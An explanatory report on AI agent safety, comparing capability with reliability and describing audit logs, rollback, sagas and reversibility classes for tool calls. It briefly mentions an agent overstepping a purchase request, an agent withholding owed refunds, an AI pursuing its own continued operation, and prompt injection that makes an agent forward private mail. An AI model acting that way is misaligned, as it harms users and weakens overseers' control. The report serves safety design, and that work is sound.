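# Does capability make AI agents safe? Audit logs and reversible actions as safety measures

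## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. It can run code, change records, move money or send messages, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them. People who deploy agents may hope that better models will make fewer mistakes. Meanwhile, they can keep audit logs, which record what the agents do, and try to make the actions reversible. The two questions are whether more capable agents are safer, and whether audit logs and undo mechanisms prevent harm or mainly satisfy auditors.

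### One tool call, from the model to the record

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent has write access to the bookings database. A passenger asks to move her flight from 12 May to 19 May. The airline's application sends her message to a language model with a list of available tools, such as change_booking. The list gives each tool's name, description and required input format.

The model outputs text, and this time the text is a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier for matching the result to the request later, the name of the tool, and the input, which here is the booking number and the new date.

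At this point the database still holds the old date. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise places execution "on the application side". The airline's program reads the request, logs in to the database with an account the airline set up for it, and changes the date from 12 May to 19 May. The database confirms the change, and the program passes the confirmation to the model, which writes a reply to the passenger. All of this can happen without an employee seeing it.

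Most protective measures go between the request and the command. The program could check that the booking belongs to the person asking. It could show an approval prompt, which requires a person to allow the action before the agent takes it. It could copy the old record before overwriting it, or write a line in a log. All of these work the same way however capable the model is.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard by which one program, the server, offers tools to another program that runs a model. Its specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of tool calls and sanitise what the tools return. It recommends, but does not require, a person able to deny tool calls, confirmation of sensitive operations, and logging of tool use "for audit purposes". A server can also label a tool as read-only or as destructive, meaning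 that it may delete or overwrite data, and a tool without a label counts as potentially destructive. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) stress that these labels are hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. They advise developers to base safety guarantees on controls that do not depend on the label.

### Capability, reliability and safety

An agent's capability is how often it achieves the goals it is given and how hard a task it can complete. Benchmarks usually report capability as a success rate. Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does what its specification requires. Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely in reliability.

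Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one part of the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run every task several times, take the share of successes p for each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. Suppose that two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. The first always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so its score is 1. The second completes every task in four attempts out of five, so its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An airline could avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it cannot do, but it has no such option with the second, which may fail at any task on any day.

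IEC 61508, an international standard for protective systems that use electronics or software, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard's definition of harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* uses a broader idea of loss that includes money and information. The broader idea is more useful for agents, which can cause losses without injuring anyone, for example by wiping a customer database. In this report, safety therefore means freedom from unacceptable harm, including financial and informational harm, judged for the whole system in its setting.

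Reliability and safety are different properties, and a system can have either one without the other. A portable heater without a tip-over switch may warm a room every evening for ten years, but it is unsafe because it will heat just as reliably when it lies face down on the carpet. If it has a tip-over switch so sensitive that footsteps trigger it, the heater is unreliable because it cuts out three times in an evening, but it does not start fires. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. For unreliable but safe behaviour, she points to operators who depart from a prescribed procedure because, in the circumstances, following it would cause an accident.

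The airline's agent, like the heater, could meet its specification and still cause harm. If its specification is to carry out cancellations promptly, and it does so for anyone who supplies a booking number, it meets the specification every time, but strangers can cancel other people's holidays. A more cautious agent that hands half its cases to a human clerk fails at much of its job but corrupts no bookings.

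An agent's safety depends on the whole system, including where the agent works and what tools it has, so judging the model alone is not enough. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is less safe in the mall. Likewise, an agent is safer working on a disposable copy of a database than on the live one. A tool's safety also depends on the agent's other tools. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers observe that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send messages out, an attacker may plant instructions in a page that cause the agent to forward private mail to an outside address.

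Researchers use "safety" in different senses, which can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one dimension of reliability, by which they mean that failures have limited consequences when they occur. An agent could score well on that measure and still belong to an unsafe system, for instance if the scored constraints left out the relevant kind of harm.

### Functional safety

In IEC 61508, functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to detect or respond to anything.

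The sensor performs a safety function, which is meant to bring a system to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a particular hazard arises. In a safe state, the system can stop or wait without causing harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, gives an example specification in its overview, IEC (2022): to prevent a certain pressure vessel from rupturing, a certain valve should open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. This specification includes the hazard, the trigger, the action and the deadline, all of which are missing from a requirement such as "The system shall be monitored."

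A stop button is a safety function only if the system can safely remain in the state the button leaves it in. For a motor, the safe state is easy to find, since a motor without current does no harm. Software agents can be harder to stop safely. If the airline's program gives up the passenger's seat on 12 May before securing one on 19 May, halting the program between the two steps leaves her with no seat.

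The standard also supplies a way of measuring what a safety function is worth. Engineers first estimate the risk with no safety function in place, and then the risk with it. In the IEC's example an installation would kill one person about every 10 years if unprotected. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 stretches the interval to about 800 years. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, breaks the benefit down further:

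actual risk reduction = maximum reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from acting wrongly

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed. It depends on what the function does and how well, so making a function more dependable does not help if it addresses the wrong hazard. Fowler's last term matters particularly for undo mechanisms, because an automatic undo that runs at the wrong time could erase a morning's legitimate bookings, a harm that did not exist before someone installed the protection.

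IEC 61508 grew out of the process industries, so it applies to a bookings database only by analogy. Its comparison of risk with and without the protective measure carries over well, but its numerical targets don't, at least until someone can estimate how often agents err in a given job.

### Logs, undo and the test for overhead

An audit log is a record, kept separately from the agent's own account, of what was done, when, by whom and with what authority. For the passenger's request, the log might record that at 14:02 the customer-service agent, acting on her message, changed the date in her booking from 12 May to 19 May. The agent's reply can't replace the log, because a model can write "your flight has been changed" whether or not the database changed.

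A rollback returns the booking, or the entire database, to an earlier saved state, such as the one at 14:01. A compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state exactly. If someone else has since taken the seat on 12 May, the airline can offer a later flight that day and a voucher. Both depend on timing. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. An action's undo window is the time during which a person or program can still reverse it. An action is irreversible if the available means can neither restore nor adequately offset its effects.

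A safety measure, such as an audit log or a way to reverse actions, is functional if removing it would raise expected harm in operation, and overhead if removing it would change only what the operator can show to an auditor. Expected harm is the sum of each harmful outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. It includes harm from later incidents that the measure would have helped to prevent.

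Suppose the airline's agent makes 10,000 booking changes a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. Each of the ten wrong bookings costs €300 to fix if it is discovered at the airport, or €3,000 in total. A clerk reads the log every evening and corrects six of the ten at almost no cost. Without the log, expected harm would rise by €1,800 a month, so the log is functional by this test. Now suppose the airline moves the clerk to another department but keeps the log running. The log's format and contents stay the same, but it has become overhead because deleting it would make no difference to any passenger.

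Research on workplace safety has also found that the value of records depends on whether people use them. For *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and observed work on 11 building sites. They define clutter as waste within a safety effort that takes up attention and resources without making the work safer, and they conclude that what looks like clutter in one organisation may be valuable in another. Their "dead-end" category covers records that nobody reads or acts on. One participant received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, which people kept submitting because management wanted the numbers. The study rests on practitioners' judgement and did not measure injuries, so it supports the distinction between used and unused records but does not show how much harm the unread reports failed to prevent.

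Overhead in this sense may still be worth having, since a company may need records to meet a legal duty or settle a dispute fairly. The prospect of an audit can also reduce harm. Shavit and colleagues argue that the point of holding somebody accountable for an agent's harms is to give people a reason to prevent them. If a company tests its agents more carefully because an investigator may one day read the log, removing the log would raise expected harm, so the log is functional. Showing this effect requires evidence beyond the existence of an audit.

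### What evidence can answer the questions

Engineering theory can show whether capability or reliability guarantees safety, and the heater example shows that reliability does not. Theory is much less useful for estimating how often capable or reliable systems are unsafe in practice. Controlled tests address that by giving models of different capability the same tasks and counting harmful actions, but a test environment may leave out the hazards that matter most in a real company. Observing deployed agents includes those hazards, but a company that adopts a better model may also give it harder work and supervise it less, which makes the effect of capability difficult to isolate.

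The most direct evidence on logs and undo would be an experiment that runs the removal test by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the measure. Case reports can show how a missing backup or an unread log contributed to a particular loss, but they can't provide a rate, because people seldom write up a deletion that was reversed within five minutes. Industries that the law has long required to keep records have more experience of whether people read them and change anything as a result, though the actions they record often have quite different undo windows from a tool call.

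## What safety engineering says about competence

Engineers were arguing about how competence relates to accidents long before software agents existed. Much of the disagreement comes from writers having different kinds of accidents in mind. A steadier hand would keep a surgeon from nicking an artery, but filling a prescription more accurately doesn't help when the prescription itself is wrong.

### The case for competence

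Many accidents happen because somebody did not know something, failed to see it, or did the right thing clumsily. Such accidents should become rarer as skill rises, and surgery offers unusually direct evidence that they do. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues collected one video from each of 20 Michigan surgeons performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively.

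The surgeons chose their own videos, and nobody assigned patients to them at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between hospitals. But the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, and a nearly threefold gap is hard to attribute entirely to such differences. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a later study of kidney surgery in the same state, also links higher ratings to less heavy bleeding and fewer readmissions.

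Road crashes seem to support the same view. *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) draws on 5,470 crashes examined by investigators from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. They recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes and to the vehicle in 2%. Among the drivers' errors, 41% were failures of recognition, such as inattention, 33% were poor decisions, and 11% were poor control of the car. NHTSA warns against the common reading of the 94% as the share of crashes that drivers cause, because the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain. If a driver takes a badly signposted bend too fast, for example, investigators can still assign the critical reason to the driver.

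An agent can also do harm through incompetence. It may confuse two passengers with the same surname, or write a database command that matches 4,000 rows instead of four. A better model should make such mistakes less often. But the surgeons in Michigan were all performing the same operation, presumably with the same aim of a healthy patient, so comparing them comes close to isolating skill. The objections from safety engineering and philosophy concern the task and the aim, which that comparison held constant.

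### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson rejects the assumption that accidents will stop if components stop failing. In engineering, a component fails when it does not do what its requirements specify, so a component can contribute to an accident without having failed.

Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on arrival. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief spurious signals, which was normal for that kind of leg. Following their requirements, the software engineers had treated such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs and the software each worked as intended, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

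Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander, because both were already reliable.

The same thing could happen at the airline. Suppose the bookings team tells the agent to cancel any booking still unpaid after 24 hours. The payments team then moves to a new provider, which takes 26 hours to report card payments. The agent cancels bookings that customers have already paid for, even though it follows its instruction exactly and the provider reports every payment within the time its contract allows. An agent that was better at finding and cancelling unpaid bookings would only make these mistakes faster.

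Whether competence helps an agent notice a mistake like this depends on the design of the system around the model. A capable agent that sees five hundred cancellations in a morning, all of them card payments, should find them odd, whereas the lander's software could only follow a rule. This is a real difference between language models and the software that Leveson had in mind. But if the program starts a fresh run of the model for each booking, no run sees more than one cancellation, so the agent can't notice the pattern.

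Organisations can fail in a similar way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, after sailing with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did, and the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let water run freely to one side. Leveson argues that the people responsible for ship design, harbour design and scheduling each decided sensibly on the information they had, without knowing how their choices would combine. The ferry is a less clear example than the lander because one man did not do his job. But his lapse was not enough by itself to cause the accident, since a sister ship had earlier made the same crossing with its doors open and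 arrived safely.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) applies the argument to organisations with long safety records. Other researchers had credited such records to a culture of reliability. The paper points out that employees can very reliably pursue goals other than safety, such as a launch date. It attributes the safety of air traffic control largely to the system's design. Engineers call the system loosely coupled because a change in one part does not quickly upset the others. Controllers work in separate sectors with few points of contact, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. An undo window gives the user of an AI agent similar time to correct a mistake.

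### What automation leaves to people

People usually supervise an agent, and their supervision helps make the system safe. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that better automation can weaken this supervision, drawing on process plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which tend to include handling abnormal situations.

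An operator who takes over in an emergency needs skills that fade without use and knowledge of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong, so the operator also needs more skill than usual but, being out of practice, has less.

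The rest of the job is watching, which people do badly. According to vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot maintain visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. One traditional remedy was to make operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but this does not work well because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, an operator cannot confirm in real time that its decisions are correct. A good automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

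Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A clerk at the airline who used to handle 100 booking changes a day might now receive only the five that the agent cannot manage. Those five are the hardest, and she no longer does the other 95, which taught her how the system behaves.

Bainbridge reasons from how people learn and pay attention. She does not compare accident rates, so her argument does not show that automated plants have more accidents. A plant that needs an out-of-practice operator to step in once a year may well be safer than one that needs a skilled operator to step in every week. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She says the response must also be automatic where a failure develops within seconds, and that if this is impossible and the consequences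 of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Researchers recently tested the claim that skill fades on doctors who use AI software to spot polyps in the bowel. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the software came into routine use. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, polyps that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before and 22.4% after. The comparison can't rule out that a change in the patients or a seasonal effect caused the drop.

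Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of the software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after, with no sign of lost skill. However, the uncertainty is wide enough that the rate among the experienced doctors could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both are also mild tests of Bainbridge's claim, because the doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient themselves, unlike an operator who only watches.

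### Skill and goals

There is also a philosophical reason why competence might not bring safety. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island, and improving the search doesn't change the goal.

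Bostrom has several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and therefore want it. On David Hume's view, beliefs alone never motivate anyone, so an agent could know what is right without wanting to do it. Even if Hume was wrong, the agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered the man irrational, but such a man could still plan brilliantly to avoid pain on other days.

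Armstrong later defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible in theory and could physically exist in our universe.

The thesis is about which combinations of skill and goals are possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent any goal one likes would be easy in practice. It also does not show how often skill and bad goals will occur together, just as knowing that a person of any height can earn any salary does not show whether tall people earn more. Developers who make models more capable also train them to do what users intend, and a more capable model may understand those intentions better. Models could therefore become more likely to do what users intend as they become more capable.

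A more skilled agent is more effective at whatever goal it has. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims, such as continuing to operate, help with nearly any final goal, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise this. The problem can arise without superintelligence. If an airline tells its agent to keep refunds low, a more persuasive agent will talk more passengers out of money the airline owes them.

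### Which errors skill should reduce

Based on these arguments, we can sort an agent's errors by whether more skill should make them rarer. An error here means any action that will cause harm unless somebody catches it, even if the agent followed its specification exactly.

| Source of the error | Example at the airline | Does more skill make it rarer? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The agent is unaware that dropping the outward flight voids the return | Yes |
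| Misjudging | It takes "next Friday" to mean the wrong date | Yes |
| Slipping | It enters booking 48113 for 48131 | Yes |
| Wrong goal | It has orders to keep refunds low, including refunds the airline owes | Not necessarily, and it may pursue the goal more effectively |
| Missing context | It cancels a "duplicate" seat that a cellist bought for her cello | Only if it can tell that something is missing and can ask |
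| Excessive authority | It needs to edit single bookings but can delete the whole table | It may slip less often, but one slip can still destroy everything |
| Fault elsewhere | The payments provider reports paid bookings as unpaid | Only if it can check another source |

The boundary between the groups is not sharp, because a capable agent may ask about the second seat or refuse an order to withhold refunds. But the first three errors depend mainly on the agent, while changing the instructions, permissions or surrounding software can remove the other four without changing the model.

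The best figures for a similar sorting come from cars. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used the national crash survey behind the 94% figure to estimate which crashes would remain if vehicles perceived hazards better than people and could not fall asleep or get drunk. Perception errors alone caused 23% of crashes and incapacitated drivers another 10%, so about a third would disappear and 67% could remain. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020), a summary from the insurers' institute that did the research, adds that even this reduction assumes perfect sensors and a road on which every vehicle drives itself.

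The 67% overstates the share of crashes that competence cannot prevent. Errors in predicting what other road users would do contributed to 17% of crashes, and errors in controlling the vehicle to 23%. Better driving should reduce both, but the 67% includes them because the researchers assumed vehicles that see better than people but otherwise make the same errors. The planning and deciding errors, which contributed to 41%, are a closer parallel to a wrong goal. They often involved speeding or illegal manoeuvres, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to drivers' preferences. A car with excellent sensors will still speed if its designers let a passenger in a hurry choose the speed.

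A single accident can involve several kinds of error. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the automated system, according to IIHS, was slow to identify her, then did not predict that she would cross, and failed to take the right evasive action.

### The arithmetic of more actions and less checking

Even if skill reduces errors, total harm can rise, because people may give a better agent more to do and check it less. The relation is simple:

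harmful actions = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not caught

Suppose an airline's agent A takes 1,000 actions a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and a clerk catches 80% of the errors. That leaves 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 harmful actions a month. Agent B gets only 0.2% wrong, so the airline gives it 20,000 actions a month and moves the clerk to other work. With no one catching its errors, B takes 20,000 × 0.002 × 1 = 40 harmful actions a month.

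To find out how accurate B would have to be to do no more harm than A, set the two products equal and solve for B's error rate:

B's error rate = A's error rate × (A's actions ÷ B's actions) × (A's uncaught share ÷ B's uncaught share)

This gives a required error rate for B of 1% × 1/20 × 0.2, or 0.01%. The rate must fall by a factor of 20 because the work grew 20-fold, and by a further factor of 5 because the share of errors that go uncaught grew fivefold. B would therefore need to be 100 times as accurate as A, but it is only five times as accurate.

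B is not as bad as its total of 40 suggests. A and B both do harm twice per thousand actions, because B's fivefold gain in accuracy exactly offsets the loss of the clerk. B's total is higher only because it takes more actions. If agents like A would otherwise have done the other 19,000 actions under the same checks, the total would also have been 40. Extra work adds harm only if the work is new or if somebody used to do it more safely.

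If the airline had checked B's actions as well as A's, the total would have been 8 harmful actions in 20,000, a fifth of A's rate, but this would have taken 20 times as much checking. If the clerk can still read only 1,000 actions a month, chosen at random, she sees 5% of B's errors and catches 80% of those, which is 1.6 of the 40 on average. If half of B's errors fall among 1,000 destructive actions and she reads only those instead, she stops 16.

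The formula does not show that its terms are related. People find it harder to stay alert for an error that occurs once in 500 actions than for one that occurs once in 100, which is Bainbridge's point about vigilance. Users may also check less as they get used to an agent.

The formula also leaves out severity, which expected harm includes and which may rise with trust. Suppose A is allowed to refund only small sums, so an uncaught error costs €40 on average, while B is allowed to refund large sums and its uncaught errors average €400. A then costs the airline €80 a month and B €16,000. Leveson describes a similar effect in pressure tanks. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

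The causes of the errors also affect the calculation. Suppose A's 1% error rate consists of 0.9% from ignorance, misjudgement and slips, and 0.1% from bad instructions and faults elsewhere. B's greater skill cuts the first part to 0.1% but doesn't change the second, so its error rate is 0.2%. A perfectly skilled successor would still have an error rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate needed to break even with A, and would take 20 harmful actions a month. To reduce the rate further, the airline would have to change the instructions, the permissions or the payments system, or bring back the clerk.

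### What theory leaves open

A lower error rate always means less harm if the number of actions, the checking and the severity of errors stay the same. Nothing in Leveson, Bainbridge or Bostrom contradicts this. Leveson grants that the old assumption about reliability has some truth in it and suited simpler systems better. The single lander accident is enough to refute a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are.

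How much skill helps also depends on the task, even when goals hardly vary. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) repeated the video method with 25 surgeons and a technically easier weight-loss operation. The skill ratings did not correlate with the overall complication rate, though higher-rated surgeons had fewer patients who bled (0.85% against 1.27%) or needed another operation (0.24% against 0.92%). Severe complications were very rare for every surgeon, so there were fewer for skill to prevent.

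For agents, too, the size of the effect has to be measured, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Giving an old and a new model the same tasks, permissions and checks can show how far the error rate has fallen. Judging whether an upgrade made the airline safer also requires knowing how much more work the new agent received, how many of its errors people still caught, and how much harm the rest did.

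## How undo works and where it stops

All agents make mistakes, and the people checking their work will miss some. Undo can still limit the harm if somebody notices in time and the system has kept what it needs to go back. To undo a mistake, software engineers usually restore a saved copy of the whole system, use a log to reverse individual changes, or take new actions that offset the old ones.

### Snapshots, logs and sagas

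A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Suppose the airline's database saves one at 14:00. At 14:20 the agent runs a faulty command that moves 4,000 bookings to the wrong day, and at 14:50 a clerk notices. An administrator stops all changes to the database and replaces the current data with the 14:00 copy. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, so snapshots are useful when the damage is large or hard to trace. But restoring the snapshot also erases every legitimate booking made between 14:00 and 14:50.

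Databases can reverse changes more precisely because they keep a log for their own use. Before changing a record, the database writes the old and new values to this log. It also groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. For example, a transaction that moves a passenger from 12 May to 19 May might release her old seat and then take a new one. If it releases the old seat but the later flight is full, the database reads the log backwards and restores each old value, so the passenger keeps her seat on 12 May.

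If both changes succeed, the database commits the transaction, which makes it permanent and visible to other users. The ordinary rollback command can no longer undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) observed this in *Can You Undo It?* with a database tool for agents that commits each update before returning a result, so the change is already permanent when the agent learns what its command did. An administrator may still be able to restore the old data using the log, by writing the old values back in a new transaction or by loading an earlier snapshot and replaying the logged changes up to 14:19. The essay *Remediation* adds that such a log can guide a manual repair when automatic undo is impossible.

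Neither method works well for a task that runs across several companies. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* uses the example of a trip. The traveller thinks of it as one thing, but its bookings are stored in separate databases, so no single database can roll all of them back.

The usual solution is older than the web. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were trying to stop long database transactions from tying up resources and delaying shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, which other transactions can run in between. Each step commits at once and has a compensating step that can offset it later. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, a saga should end in one of two ways:

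T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything succeeded)

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the step after Tⱼ failed)

Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps, and the third fails.

| Order | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book a flight for €300 | Confirmed |
| T₂ | Book a hire car at a discount for passengers on that flight | Confirmed |
| T₃ | Book a hotel | Fails because the hotel is full |
| C₂ | Cancel the car | No charge |
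| C₁ | Cancel the flight | The airline refunds €260 and keeps €40 |

The hotel step needs no compensation because it never booked anything. The other two steps need it in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the flight first, the car company could withdraw the discount and charge a cancellation fee based on the full price. The traveller loses €40 and has no trip, but she isn't left with a car booking she can't use.

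The program that runs the saga has to record completed steps somewhere that survives a crash. Otherwise, if it restarts after T₂, it will have no record of the car and flight it needs to cancel. A cancellation can also fail, for example because the car company's server doesn't respond, and then the program has to try again. Sending a compensation twice should therefore be harmless. Cancelling booking 771 twice has the same effect as cancelling it once, but refunding €260 twice pays out €520 unless the payment service recognises the repeat.

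Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other people can see and act on it before the saga ends. While the agent was trying to book the hotel, another traveller may have found the flight full and bought a ticket elsewhere, and cancelling the seat doesn't bring that customer back. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as undoing effects "in a semantic manner, rather than by physically restoring a prior state". Compensation guarantees a consistent database, but that database may differ from the one that would have existed without the transaction. However, compensation leaves other people's later transactions intact, whereas restoring a snapshot would erase them.

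Some steps have no useful compensation, so it makes sense to leave them until last. An agent that emails the itinerary to the traveller's client before the hotel confirms may have to send an embarrassing correction.

### When the earlier state can come back exactly

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The system recorded the earlier state in full before the change.
- Whoever made the change already has the authority to write the earlier state back, without anyone else's help.
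- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may provide only one of the things undo requires, a record of the earlier state. If the airline's log contains a booking's old date, the agent can restore that date only if it still has permission to edit the booking. An agent that removes a clerk's database access may know exactly what access the clerk had but still need an administrator to restore it. If the passenger has already received the wrong date and booked a hotel for it, restoring the flight booking doesn't change the hotel booking.

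Waghmare and Sufi derive five classes of action, R0 to R4, from these conditions. They applied the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for offering tools to agents. Several of the examples below come from Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, mostly computer code.

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
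|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Viewing the changes selected for the next Git version | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact, by the agent itself | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | To an acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the selection for the next Git version | Ask every time | 39 |
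| R4, irreversible | Neither restoration nor compensation | Running any command that changes a database | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 |

Creating a table counts only as compensable, because deleting it can leave behind a small internal table that the database made for numbering rows. Running a database command counts as R4 because the registry classifies each tool by its broadest possible effect, and such a command could delete data that nobody has copied. More specific rules can lower the class for particular inputs. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4 until somebody classifies it.

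The 115 tools in R4 make up 21% of the registry, but 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These figures count tools rather than calls, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. The ratings are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI help, he gave only 75 the same rating and most of the others a higher one. The registry is therefore better evidence that many tools lack a dependable undo than that the number is exactly 115.

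An operator can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state first. The operator has to declare what the system will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class and the agent has to follow that class's stricter rule. A saved copy can't undo a disclosure, though. Sending a customer's medical details to a stranger stays in R4 even if the sender can delete the message, because the stranger may have read it.

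Waghmare and Sufi's treatment of side effects is more debatable. If a tool changes a booking and the system automatically notifies the passenger, they classify the action by whether the booking can be restored. A reviewer who also counted the notification could reasonably put the action in a higher class.

Reversibility also differs from severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Sending a thank-you note to a customer can't be undone, but it is almost always harmless. A hospital may be able to rebook a cancelled operation, but the patient could get worse before the new date.

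### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

A single task can combine actions that are easy and hard to undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that scores the available undo path before the agent acts and refuses the action if the score is too low. A person first writes down, for each tool, what could reverse it and how well. The program uses these entries to assemble a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

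- If another tool reverses the action exactly, the step scores w, the person's confidence in the entry.
- If the action is reversible only under a certain condition, the step scores w when the condition holds and 0 when it does not.
- If another action offsets it at a loss, the step scores w × (1 − loss).
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, the step scores 0.

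A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose a passenger wants to change both her baggage and her flight. Undoing the baggage change scores 0.95. The airline could rebook her on the old flight, but at a new price, so the person has entered a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 for that step. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The sequence therefore also scores 0.63, and the program blocks the call. With a confidence of 0.9, the flight step would pass only if the loss were at most 1 − 0.80/0.9, or about 11%.

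Taking the minimum prevents steps that are easy to undo from hiding one that is hard to undo. If the program averaged the scores, nine steps at 0.95 and one irreversible step at 0 would give 0.855 and pass. But the minimum doesn't fall as small losses add up. Ten steps that each score 0.81 pass just as one does, even if the traveller would have to pay ten cancellation fees. Kang and colleagues calculate cumulative loss separately, but they use it only to choose among undo paths that have already passed.

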